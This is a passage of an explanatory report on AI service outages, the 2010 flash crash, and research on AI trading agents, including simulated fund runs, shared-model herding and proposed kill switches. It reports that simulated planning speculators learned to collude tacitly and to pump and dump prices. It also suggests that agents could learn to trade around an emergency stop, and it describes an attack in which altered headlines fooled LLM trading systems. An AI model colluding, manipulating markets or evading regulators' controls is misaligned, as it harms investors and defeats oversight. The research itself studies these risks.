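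Ookla counted 39 bad days for Claude and two for ChatGPT in a 90-day quarter in early 2026. At those rates, about one day a quarter would be bad for both even if their faults were unrelated, so failures on the same day are weak evidence of a common cause.

The seven-minute gap between the Claude and Grok failures is harder to explain as coincidence. If Claude had one fault on each of its bad days, starting at a random time, a fault would begin within seven minutes of a given Grok failure in about one in 240 cases. The chance would be higher if faults cluster in working hours or if Claude has several in a day. Still, the timing is much stronger evidence of a common cause for Claude and Grok than for Claude and ChatGPT.

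### What users did and what they lost

There is little record of how organisations coped. Some people reportedly tried ChatGPT after losing another service, and many complained online. The University of Iowa issued an undated notice, possibly about another day, on outages at Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The university told staff and students to try again shortly or use other tools for critical tasks, and said it had seen no direct effect on its own users.

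Nobody appears to have published a measured loss from 3 September, in money, working hours or harm to customers. Dai lists possible effects of downtime, from lost revenue to delayed decisions, but not recorded effects of this outage. The resilience loss is also unknown, because the companies didn't say what share of requests failed. For Claude, it would have been 288 percent-hours if every request had failed for the full 2 hours and 53 minutes, and 29 if one in ten had.

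### Which fallbacks would have worked

The timeline shows which backups were available to a firm that relied on the affected Claude models. The entries in the table hold if the firm could switch at once and each service was unavailable for as long as its company reported trouble.

| Backup | How much of Claude's 173 minutes it would have covered |
|---|---|
| Grok | 7 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 80 minutes |
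| OpenAI's models through the API | Possibly all |
| Gemini | Probably all |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nearly all |

Grok would have been almost useless as a second supplier that morning, while another Anthropic model would apparently have worked for most of it. A firm can often set up a second model from the same company quickly, and it can help when a fault affects only some models. It may not be a good backup in general, though, since a fault in Anthropic's login service could stop all the company's models.

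A backup also has to be set up before the outage. Google never confirmed a general failure of Gemini, though user reports of problems rose. International Business Times noted trouble with newly created API keys, the codes that let a firm's software connect, in Google's AI Studio, where developers get access to its models. A firm that already had a key could probably have switched to Gemini, but one that signed up that morning might not have been able to connect.

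Ticong recommends taking the main model out of a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task with the backup. They should not have to request access, rewrite their instructions or wait for engineers to reconnect the software. This test can reveal missing permissions or lost context when there is no outage, but not whether the second supplier has capacity for everyone else who switches at the same time.

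Suppose one AI service usually handles 100 million requests an hour and a smaller one handles 20 million, and each can handle a quarter more than its usual load. If the smaller service fails and all its users move to the larger one, demand there rises to 120 million, below its limit of 125 million. If the larger one fails and only a tenth of its users move, demand at the smaller one rises to 30 million, above its limit of 25 million, and it then fails its own customers too. A contract that reserves capacity would protect a firm better than an ordinary account, but somebody has to pay for machines that are idle most of the time.

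International Business Times reported that some commentators suggested firms run smaller open-source models on their own computers. Such a model would keep working if the data centre in Memphis failed, and no supplier could switch it off. The firm would need enough hardware for its full workload and would probably have to accept weaker results. If a local model kept a service at 60% of normal during a complete three-hour outage, the loss would be 120 percent-hours instead of 300. A local model may be good enough for sorting customers' messages, but not for work that only the strongest models can do.

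Many users would lose less time by working by hand or waiting during a three-hour outage than by maintaining a second supplier. Suppose a firm's 50 programmers lose a third of their output while Claude is down for 173 minutes, which amounts to about 48 hours of work. If maintaining and testing a second supplier takes 200 hours a year, the firm saves time only if there are more than four such outages a year, even if the second supplier works perfectly. A firm that uses an agent to approve urgent payments has a stronger reason to pay for a second supplier, because its customers may not be able to wait.

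Manual work is a better fallback during a short outage than after a supplier withdraws permanently. Staff can postpone other tasks for a morning, but not for the months it may take to rebuild a service around another model. Firms therefore need to plan both for outages lasting hours and for the time it would take to replace a supplier.

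## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Something had broken in each of the AI outages of September 2026, but markets can fail even when their software works as its owners intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The fullest official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main explanation is that trading programs reacted to one another, without any malfunction.

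### Order books, liquidity and fast traders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches a new sell order with the highest offer to buy, then with the next highest, so a large sell order pushes the price down as it uses up the offers. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so liquidity depends on intermediaries who buy from one investor and sell to another a little later. By 2010 the busiest of these were high-frequency traders, firms that use software that can trade many times a second and that rarely hold much for long.

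The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund called SPY tracks the same index. When the E-Mini becomes cheaper than SPY, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-Mini and sell SPY or the shares in the index, which pulls the prices back together.

### The afternoon minute by minute

The times below are Eastern, and the figures come from the joint report.

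| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
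| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:45 | Many automated traders in individual shares pause, and some withdraw |
| About 2:51 | The automated sale ends |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

By the time the sale began, Europe's debt crisis had unsettled investors, and offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays supplied the selling algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

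The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual orders with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Tying sales to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. It works badly when the trading consists of fast traders passing the same contracts around. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, starting with 900 contracts. If the buyers keep them, volume rises to 10,900, the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute, and its sales level off at about 989 a minute.

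Now suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands six times within the minute. The first 900 contracts add 5,400 to the volume, so the algorithm sells 1,386 in the second minute and 1,648 in the third. Its sales settle at about 1,957, twice as many as before, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. In general, if other trading is B contracts a minute and each contract sold changes hands r times, total volume settles at

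V = B / (1 − 0.09r).

This works only while r is below 1/0.09, or about 11. Above that, each minute's sales create enough volume to make the next minute's sales larger, until the algorithm has nothing left to sell.

By 2:45 the real algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It must then have sold the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes, roughly two and a half times as fast, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash on its own. The number of willing buyers also mattered. Just before the trading pause, the waiting offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

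### One pause that helped and many that hurt

The five-second pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), the exchange designed it to stop chains of automatic sell orders from moving the E-Mini by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one at the start of each day. In those five seconds, a long time for a trading program, selling pressure eased and more offers to buy arrived.

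Meanwhile, software at many firms that traded individual shares stopped trading when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that people could check what was happening. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but these firms' pauses removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some of those orders came from small investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell far enough.

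The usual fallbacks didn't have enough capacity. Some firms switched to manual trading but could cover only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many of the firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the public exchanges, where offers were already running out. Waymo's hotline also had too little capacity during the San Francisco blackout.

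Market makers had to offer both a buying and a selling price. They could meet this duty with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them. When the real offers ran out, some orders reached the stub quotes, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

*The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* records that shares in 18 of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index fell by at least 5% between 2:40 and 2:50. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40. A sale at a 50% discount did not qualify for cancellation under that rule.

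### Why withdrawing made sense for each firm

The firms that withdrew had good reasons. They told regulators they had worried that prices might be wrong because of bad data, that their losses might exceed their limits, and that their systems might not cope with the volume. Prices were falling across so many kinds of securities that some also feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

Even a small risk that the price will keep falling can be enough to stop a firm from buying. Suppose a firm makes two cents by buying a share and reselling it, but loses $2 if the price keeps falling. Buying is profitable on average only if the chance of a further fall is below about 1%, and few people could have been that confident at 2:45 p.m.

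The chance of a further fall depends on what the other firms do. Buying is safe if most of them keep buying, because the price then steadies. If most leave, the few that stay take the losses, so each firm does better to leave when it expects the others to. Each firm's risk limit therefore protected that firm but made the market more dangerous for everyone else.

The possibility of cancelled trades made buying even less attractive. A firm might buy a share at a very low price and sell it at a higher one, only for the exchange to cancel the purchase but not the sale, leaving the firm owing a share it didn't have. Cancelling trades made at absurd prices was fair to people who had sold for a penny, but the fear of cancellation discouraged the bargain hunters who could have stopped the fall.

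### The dispute over causes

The day after the regulators published their findings, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Researchers have argued ever since about how much high-frequency traders were to blame.

Kirilenko and colleagues had transaction records for every account that traded the E-Mini between 3 and 6 May, more than 15,000 in all. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order of 75,000. During the fall, the second-by-second relationship between holdings and price changed for the slower market makers but did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders.

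Kirilenko and colleagues changed the wording of their conclusion as they revised the paper. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they reported only that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

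In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders were behind 34% of purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. They were apparently taking the last offers at the old price before slower traders could update them, and they did much the same when prices fell. A program that quickly sells off its holdings does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but the same rule pushes the price down further when buyers are scarce. The fact that these traders did not change their behaviour during the crash is therefore weak evidence that they did no harm.

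Accounts also differ on what the arbitrageurs did. The regulators concluded that they spread the fall by buying cheap E-Minis and selling SPY and individual shares. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the link between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and recovery. If so, the large seller lost its indirect access to buyers in the share market when the futures market was running short of them. The links that spread a shock between markets also let more people help absorb it. Both accounts could be right about different minutes, since the regulators also thought that prices may have moved too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up.

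In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes it look as if many people want to sell. The CFTC alleged that for more than two hours on 6 May these orders put $170 million to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

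Sarao's plea shows that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint, he switched the program off at 2:40 pm, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. The regulators' 2010 report did not blame him. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later analysed the trading in milliseconds and thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, which they attributed to the large sale and the state of the market that day. Their account seems the best explanation of what started the fall. The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour probably made it deeper, and Sarao's orders may have helped thin the market beforehand.

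### What automated trading saves on ordinary days

Investors pay for liquidity through the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically. The change made algorithmic trading easier and reached different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare them. They reported in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, but cautioned that markets had been calm and mostly rising during the period they studied.

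Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied sudden, extreme price movements on Nasdaq. When a single stock moved, high-frequency traders on average bought what others were selling, or sold what others were buying, which steadied the price. When several stocks moved at once, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. Averages over many separate shocks would therefore overstate how dependable they are in a market-wide crisis.

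High-frequency traders make some of their ordinary profits at other traders' expense. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange data to study races to accept outdated offers, and estimated that ending these races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. This is a reason to change how exchanges handle very fast orders, but it does not mean that investors would save money if people traded by hand.

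### Price limits and trading halts since 2010

The SEC's chairman told Congress on 20 May that the exchanges and FINRA had proposed a five-minute pause in trading any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. For most of the trading day, this system prevents trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% above or below their average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

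Regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole share market. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not reach.

Halts in individual securities caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when the new system stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought them and sold the underlying shares, but they couldn't do this safely when either might stop trading at any moment. As in 2010, scattered pauses removed buyers who depended on several markets at once. The exchanges later coordinated how halted securities reopen. Any scheme for halting AI agents would need to avoid the same problem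 with scattered pauses.

A market-wide halt can also backfire if traders expect it. China introduced one in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

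The US version did better in March 2020, when prices fell as Covid-19 spread, triggering the 15-minute halt on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts worked as intended and found no significant rush to sell as prices neared the threshold. The halts did not stop prices from falling further, and the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March. But investors had real reasons to sell that month, and a halt only gives them time to think. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the index fell 6% in one day without reaching the threshold.

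The price limits are automated too, and many exchanges share them. On 3 June 2024, the system that publishes them for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange sent out wrong limits, apparently because of new software. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value, and the exchange halted trading in dozens of securities. The operator fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that was still running the old software.

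## AI investors in simulated fund runs

The trading firms that stopped buying on 6 May 2010 did so partly because they expected others to stop. Investors in a fund can face the same choice, and a sound fund can lose much of its value if they withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Economists have begun to replace the investors in models of such runs with AI agents, to see whether the agents behave as theory predicts.

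### Why investors leave a fund that would survive

A mutual fund pools its investors' money and lets them redeem their shares for cash at that day's value. To raise the cash, the fund may have to sell assets quickly and at a discount. Investors who leave still get that day's value, so those who stay bear the loss.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, turned a standard model of this problem into an experiment. Their fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty never leave, and the other 30 choose at the same moment whether to redeem or stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise it. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

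payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2θ, so the fund is worth keeping whenever θ is above 0.5.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and only 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay if they expect a few others to redeem, but redeem if they expect 25 others to. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.76 it is better to stay even if every other active investor redeems. Between those two values, a run can happen on a fund worth keeping, but only because the fund has to sell its assets at a discount. If it could sell them at full value, redemptions would cost the remaining investors nothing.

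### Agents that learned to run

The first kind of agent used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every round, it adjusts the value of the action it took:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × reward.

An agent usually takes the action with the higher value, but sometimes picks at random to explore. It does this less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues trained 30 such agents together for 500,000 rounds, and repeated the training 25 times.

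When the fund's return was certain, the agents all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. This is the best rule for an investor who assumes that each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay, and early in training the others did choose almost at random. The result was fairly reassuring, since theory allows runs at values of θ up to 0.76.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. θ became the probability that the investments paid off, and investors who stayed got nothing if the investments failed. The average return was the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved the same way. But the Q-learning agents now kept redeeming together until θ reached about 0.85. At that level, staying pays 1.70 on average if everyone stays and 1.11 even if all the others leave, so none of the agents had a reason to redeem.

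Psychologists call the cause the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on a cold one. Each default cuts the value an agent's table gives to staying by a tenth. Six defaults in a row lower it from 1.70 to 0.90, less than the certain 1 from redeeming, and a longer bad patch with a few good rounds in it can do the same. The agent then redeems every time except in its increasingly rare random trials, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its table. The agents move together because one default affects everyone who stayed, and because each exit lowers the payoff for those who remain.

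The size of the losses mattered a lot. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which the agents stopped running fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only postponed the run. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant exploration would make the tables more accurate, but consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. A firm that trains its agents in a simulator can explore cheaply, but what the agents learn will be only as good as the simulator.

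### Language models that disagreed

For the second kind of agent, Anand and colleagues made 30 separate requests to R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each request described the game and its payoffs and asked for a decision. The model did not learn from round to round. It wrote out its reasoning, which a second language model sorted into types.

All 30 AI investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Between those ranges, some redeemed and others stayed. Their arithmetic was almost perfect. At θ = 0.6, for example, they correctly worked out that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others redeem. But they made different assumptions about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because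 they assumed that everyone would play safe, gave both choices equal odds, or looked only at the worst case.

These were copies of one model reading identical text, with the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to tip the reasoning toward one assumption or another, because the description gave no basis for choosing between them. So sharing a model doesn't guarantee that agents act alike, and a supervisor who knows the state of the fund can't work out how many investors will leave. But a partial run does less damage than a full one. If 15 investors redeem at θ = 0.6, those who stay get 1.07, less than 1.20 but more than the leavers got.

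Default risk barely changed the language models' decisions, because they calculated with average returns and had no history of losses to react to. Their reasoning became more consistent when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the true value. Although each had less information about the fund, they now had a common method for predicting one another. All 30 reasoned that investors would redeem if their reading fell below a cutoff, which is about 0.57 in theory. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed.

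Fewer copies redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investing from the request. They suspect that training on human feedback makes language models cautious about money. If so, a company that rewords its investment agent's standing instructions could shift the behaviour of all its customers at once.

The experiment tested only one language model, in a game it played once, and did not mix language-model and Q-learning agents. The Q-learning agents were much simpler than a modern trading system. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that an agent's design matters than it does about how any particular product would behave.

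### Why more agents do not average out

If millions of investors make independent mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out. Shared mistakes don't. Suppose each of N agents takes an action, such as buying or selling some number of shares, that varies with variance σ², and any two agents' actions have correlation r. To get the variance of their average, add N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) pairwise terms of rσ², then divide by N²:

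variance of the average = σ²(r + (1 − r)/N).

For 100 independent agents, the variance of the average trade is 0.01σ². With r = 0.3 it is 0.307σ², about 31 times as large. If each agent's trade typically varies by one share, the total typically varies by 10 shares for 100 independent agents and by about 55 for 100 correlated ones. Adding more correlated agents hardly helps, because the variance of the average can't fall below 0.3σ². The average trade of a million such agents varies about as much as that of three or four independent agents.

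The correlation r limits the benefit of extra agents, much as b, the share of failures with a common cause, limited the benefit of extra backups. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar limit for severe losses when many agents use one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build their own products. The limit holds for any number of agents.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimated how this might apply to AI wealth managers, which read the news, choose investments and trade for individual clients. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli combined that share with published estimates of how far different models agree, and assumed that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from the client's own circumstances. On these figures, the agents' combined views vary as much as those of about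 two independent investors. Dividing the clients evenly among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because competing models also tend to agree.

If the formula uses a value of r from calm days, that value may be far too low in a crisis. It also matters whether r measures how similar the agents' opinions are or how closely their trades coincide, because two agents can hold the same opinion of a company and trade at different times, or disagree about every company and still sell everything on the same afternoon.

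### Shared models or shared selling rules

Kohli's simulation separates these two possibilities. It uses the price history of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022 and adds AI wealth managers that hold 5% of the market in the standard case. The agents' views come from a few foundation models. Half the agents also have a rule to cut a client's holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% have a rule to halve the holdings once the client has lost 15%. Agents trade more after large price moves because clients then open the app more often.

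Kohli measured the danger by how far the agents themselves pushed the market down over five days, and recorded the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. This was 0.62% when the agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients.

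Concentrating clients in one model had no such effect. Splitting them equally among ten providers changed the measure by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. The agents mostly acted on their views by moving money from one share to another, so even a strong shared opinion led to little selling of the market as a whole. The automatic rules, by contrast, made agents sell everything at once. Adding random noise to break up the shared opinions made matters worse, because the agents then traded constantly at their clients' expense.

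When a model was wrong about the whole market, the market fell much further if the model's provider served most of the clients. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. If every provider's agents received the false information, the market fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

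Such an error is technically easy to cause. In a test described in The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, researchers at the University of Liechtenstein altered headlines in ways that people would barely notice, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. The altered headlines fooled all ten language-model trading systems the researchers had built. In the worst case, tampering with news about one share on one day lowered a system's total return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points.

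Kohli also concludes that shared views drive crowding, in which many investors pile into or out of the same few shares, but his figures support this only weakly. Diversifying the providers reduced the most extreme movements between shares by 1% in the standard case and 5% when agents held stronger views, and the 1% reduction could be due to chance. Fitting advice more closely to each client reduced these movements by 10% and 15% respectively.

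Three changes to the automation cut the falls substantially:

- Spreading each trade over five days reduced the measure by 24%.
- Giving agents different thresholds and different ways of estimating risk reduced it by 52%.
- Capping the agents' total trading on days when it was unusually heavy reduced it by 35%.

Together they reduced it by 63%, with no measurable loss for clients. Varying the thresholds worked best against selling triggered by volatility, and slower trading worked best against selling triggered by losses.

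The danger barely showed in ordinary statistics. The market's yearly volatility was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of it. But in a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly shallower, because they had sold early and were already buying back.

Kohli, an independent researcher, wrote the paper alone, and his results depend on his assumptions. His agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. He chose how many of them use each selling rule, and nobody in the simulation steps in to buy when the agents sell too cheaply. The agents also use their views to adjust a long-term plan for each client, and they rarely take a client out of the market. In *Ex Machina*, investors could only stay in the fund or leave entirely, and a shared way of reasoning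 could empty it without any selling rule. Concentration in one model may therefore matter more than Kohli found if people let agents make decisions that large.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning investors lost money by running on the fund, so a firm that noticed this would want to fix them. By contrast, Itay Goldstein and Winston Dou, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, study agents that destabilise a market because doing so is profitable.

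In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), self-taught speculators traded against one another and earned higher profits than competition would allow, without agreeing or communicating. Goldstein (2026), in slides for the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, distinguishes two causes. When prices contained little random noise, the agents learned to trade gently and to respond to price movements that suggested another agent had stopped doing so. When prices were noisy, a flaw in how the agents learned led them to give up on aggressive trading too early. He calls the first cause "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

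In a newer study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) gives the speculators a planning module that works out how a trade now will change later opportunities. The market also contains feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing. The planning agents buy heavily at the same time, which pushes the price up and draws in the feedback traders. The planning agents then sell in a coordinated way at a profit. They can also do the reverse, first driving the price too low.

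This kind of cooperation ought to be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't do their part. In the simulations, the agents overcame both problems with rules that respond to past prices, again without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that greatly increased the market's fragility.

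An automatic rule to sell after losses is a kind of feedback trading, so agents like these might be able to exploit Kohli's wealth managers. Neither study tests that combination. Such exploitation would be hard to prosecute, because proving collusion usually requires evidence of communication or shared intent. Goldstein says early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over such algorithms in many cases.

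### What officials concluded in 2026

Central bankers had worried about this for some time. Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that self-taught trading programs could learn to amplify shocks. In February 2025, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation and feed bubbles and crashes, which is close to what Dou's simulations produced.

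In January 2026, a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter. She wrote that the Bank was simulating how AI agents might trade, focusing on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

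In *Agents of change*, a speech at the Sintra forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could then make a stressed market more volatile. She said supervisors should therefore ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together, as well as whether each firm manages its own models properly. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

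She called cyberattacks her most immediate concern about AI and financial stability, ahead of trading. She mostly raised questions for research about trading and announced no new rules for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's August symposium, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends separate markets that keep a human fallback. These would preserve people who know how to trade without AI, but they would also split buyers and sellers among more markets, which could make each one less liquid.

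### The proposed emergency stop

Breeden asks in the speech whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Exchanges already halt trading after large price falls, but a switch aimed at AI would face several further problems.

First, somebody has to know which orders come from AI agents. An exchange sees the order and the firm that sent it, but not necessarily what kind of program made the decision. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect this information, along with details of how firms trained their agents. Even then, it would be unclear how to label an order that a trader places by hand on a chatbot's advice.

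The word "faulty" is also a problem, because the language models in the fund experiment calculated correctly and the planning speculators did what their training rewarded. A switch that requires evidence of a malfunction might never operate in such cases. Triggering it when prices fall would remove the need for that evidence, but the switch would then work much like an ordinary trading halt.

Stopping only the AI agents would remove buyers as well as sellers, as the scattered pauses did in 2010. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. If the switch stopped most of this trading, the remaining traders would have to absorb every sale. Agents that plan ahead could also learn where the trigger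 is and sell just before prices reach it, or push prices towards it.

A stop on trading also wouldn't end a run on a fund, because investors could still ask for their money back. A better remedy might be to make investors who leave pay the cost of leaving. In the *Ex Machina* fund, an investor who left would get 0.80 instead of 1, and the fund would need to sell only 1 worth of assets to raise that amount. Those who stayed would lose nothing, so nobody would have to guess what the others were about to do. Many real funds can adjust their prices this way, though they have to estimate the discount during a crisis. The adjustment might not stop the Q-learning agents from leaving, because the values for staying in their tables would still be too low after a series of defaults.

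Capping trading is milder than stopping it. Kohli's cap took effect when the agents' combined trades reached 20% of a normal day's volume. On its own, the cap was triggered on about 15% of days, which is far too often for an emergency measure. When the agents also had varied rules and traded more slowly, it was triggered on 0.7% of days. Platforms could add up their trades in encrypted form so that the supervisor would see only the total. Kohli found that the noise added to protect clients' privacy made almost no difference with a million clients or more. Every large platform, including those in other countries, would still have to take part.

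### From the simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms have an advantage over experiments on people. A simulation can use the same algorithm a firm would use, while a student who plays an investor in a laboratory may behave quite differently from a professional. This argument is sound only if firms do use similar algorithms, and even then, the researchers have invented the market around them.

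Breeden's description of cautious use seems to conflict with the estimate that machine learning handles most share trading, but both could be true if the estimate mainly counts programs that carry out decisions within limits that people set. The simulated agents had no such limits. In a real firm, a risk manager might overrule an agent that tried to withdraw from a sound fund, although the approval studies described earlier suggest that firms can't rely on this.

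The Straits Times reports that Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University studied nearly a million holdings of real funds and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since those firms may have other things in common. Funds with similar holdings will sell the same shares if they need cash at the same time, though the similarity alone isn't a run.

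The experiments also suggest that AI agents could calm markets. The language models never ran from a strong fund, and past defaults could not influence them because they had no memory of any. With private readings of θ, they followed a cutoff of about 0.57, so they would abandon a fund worth keeping only between 0.50 and 0.57. With exact and public information, theory allows such a run anywhere up to 0.76. Slightly different readings also stopped the Q-learning agents from all leaving together when there was no default risk, although more of them left on average than theory predicts.

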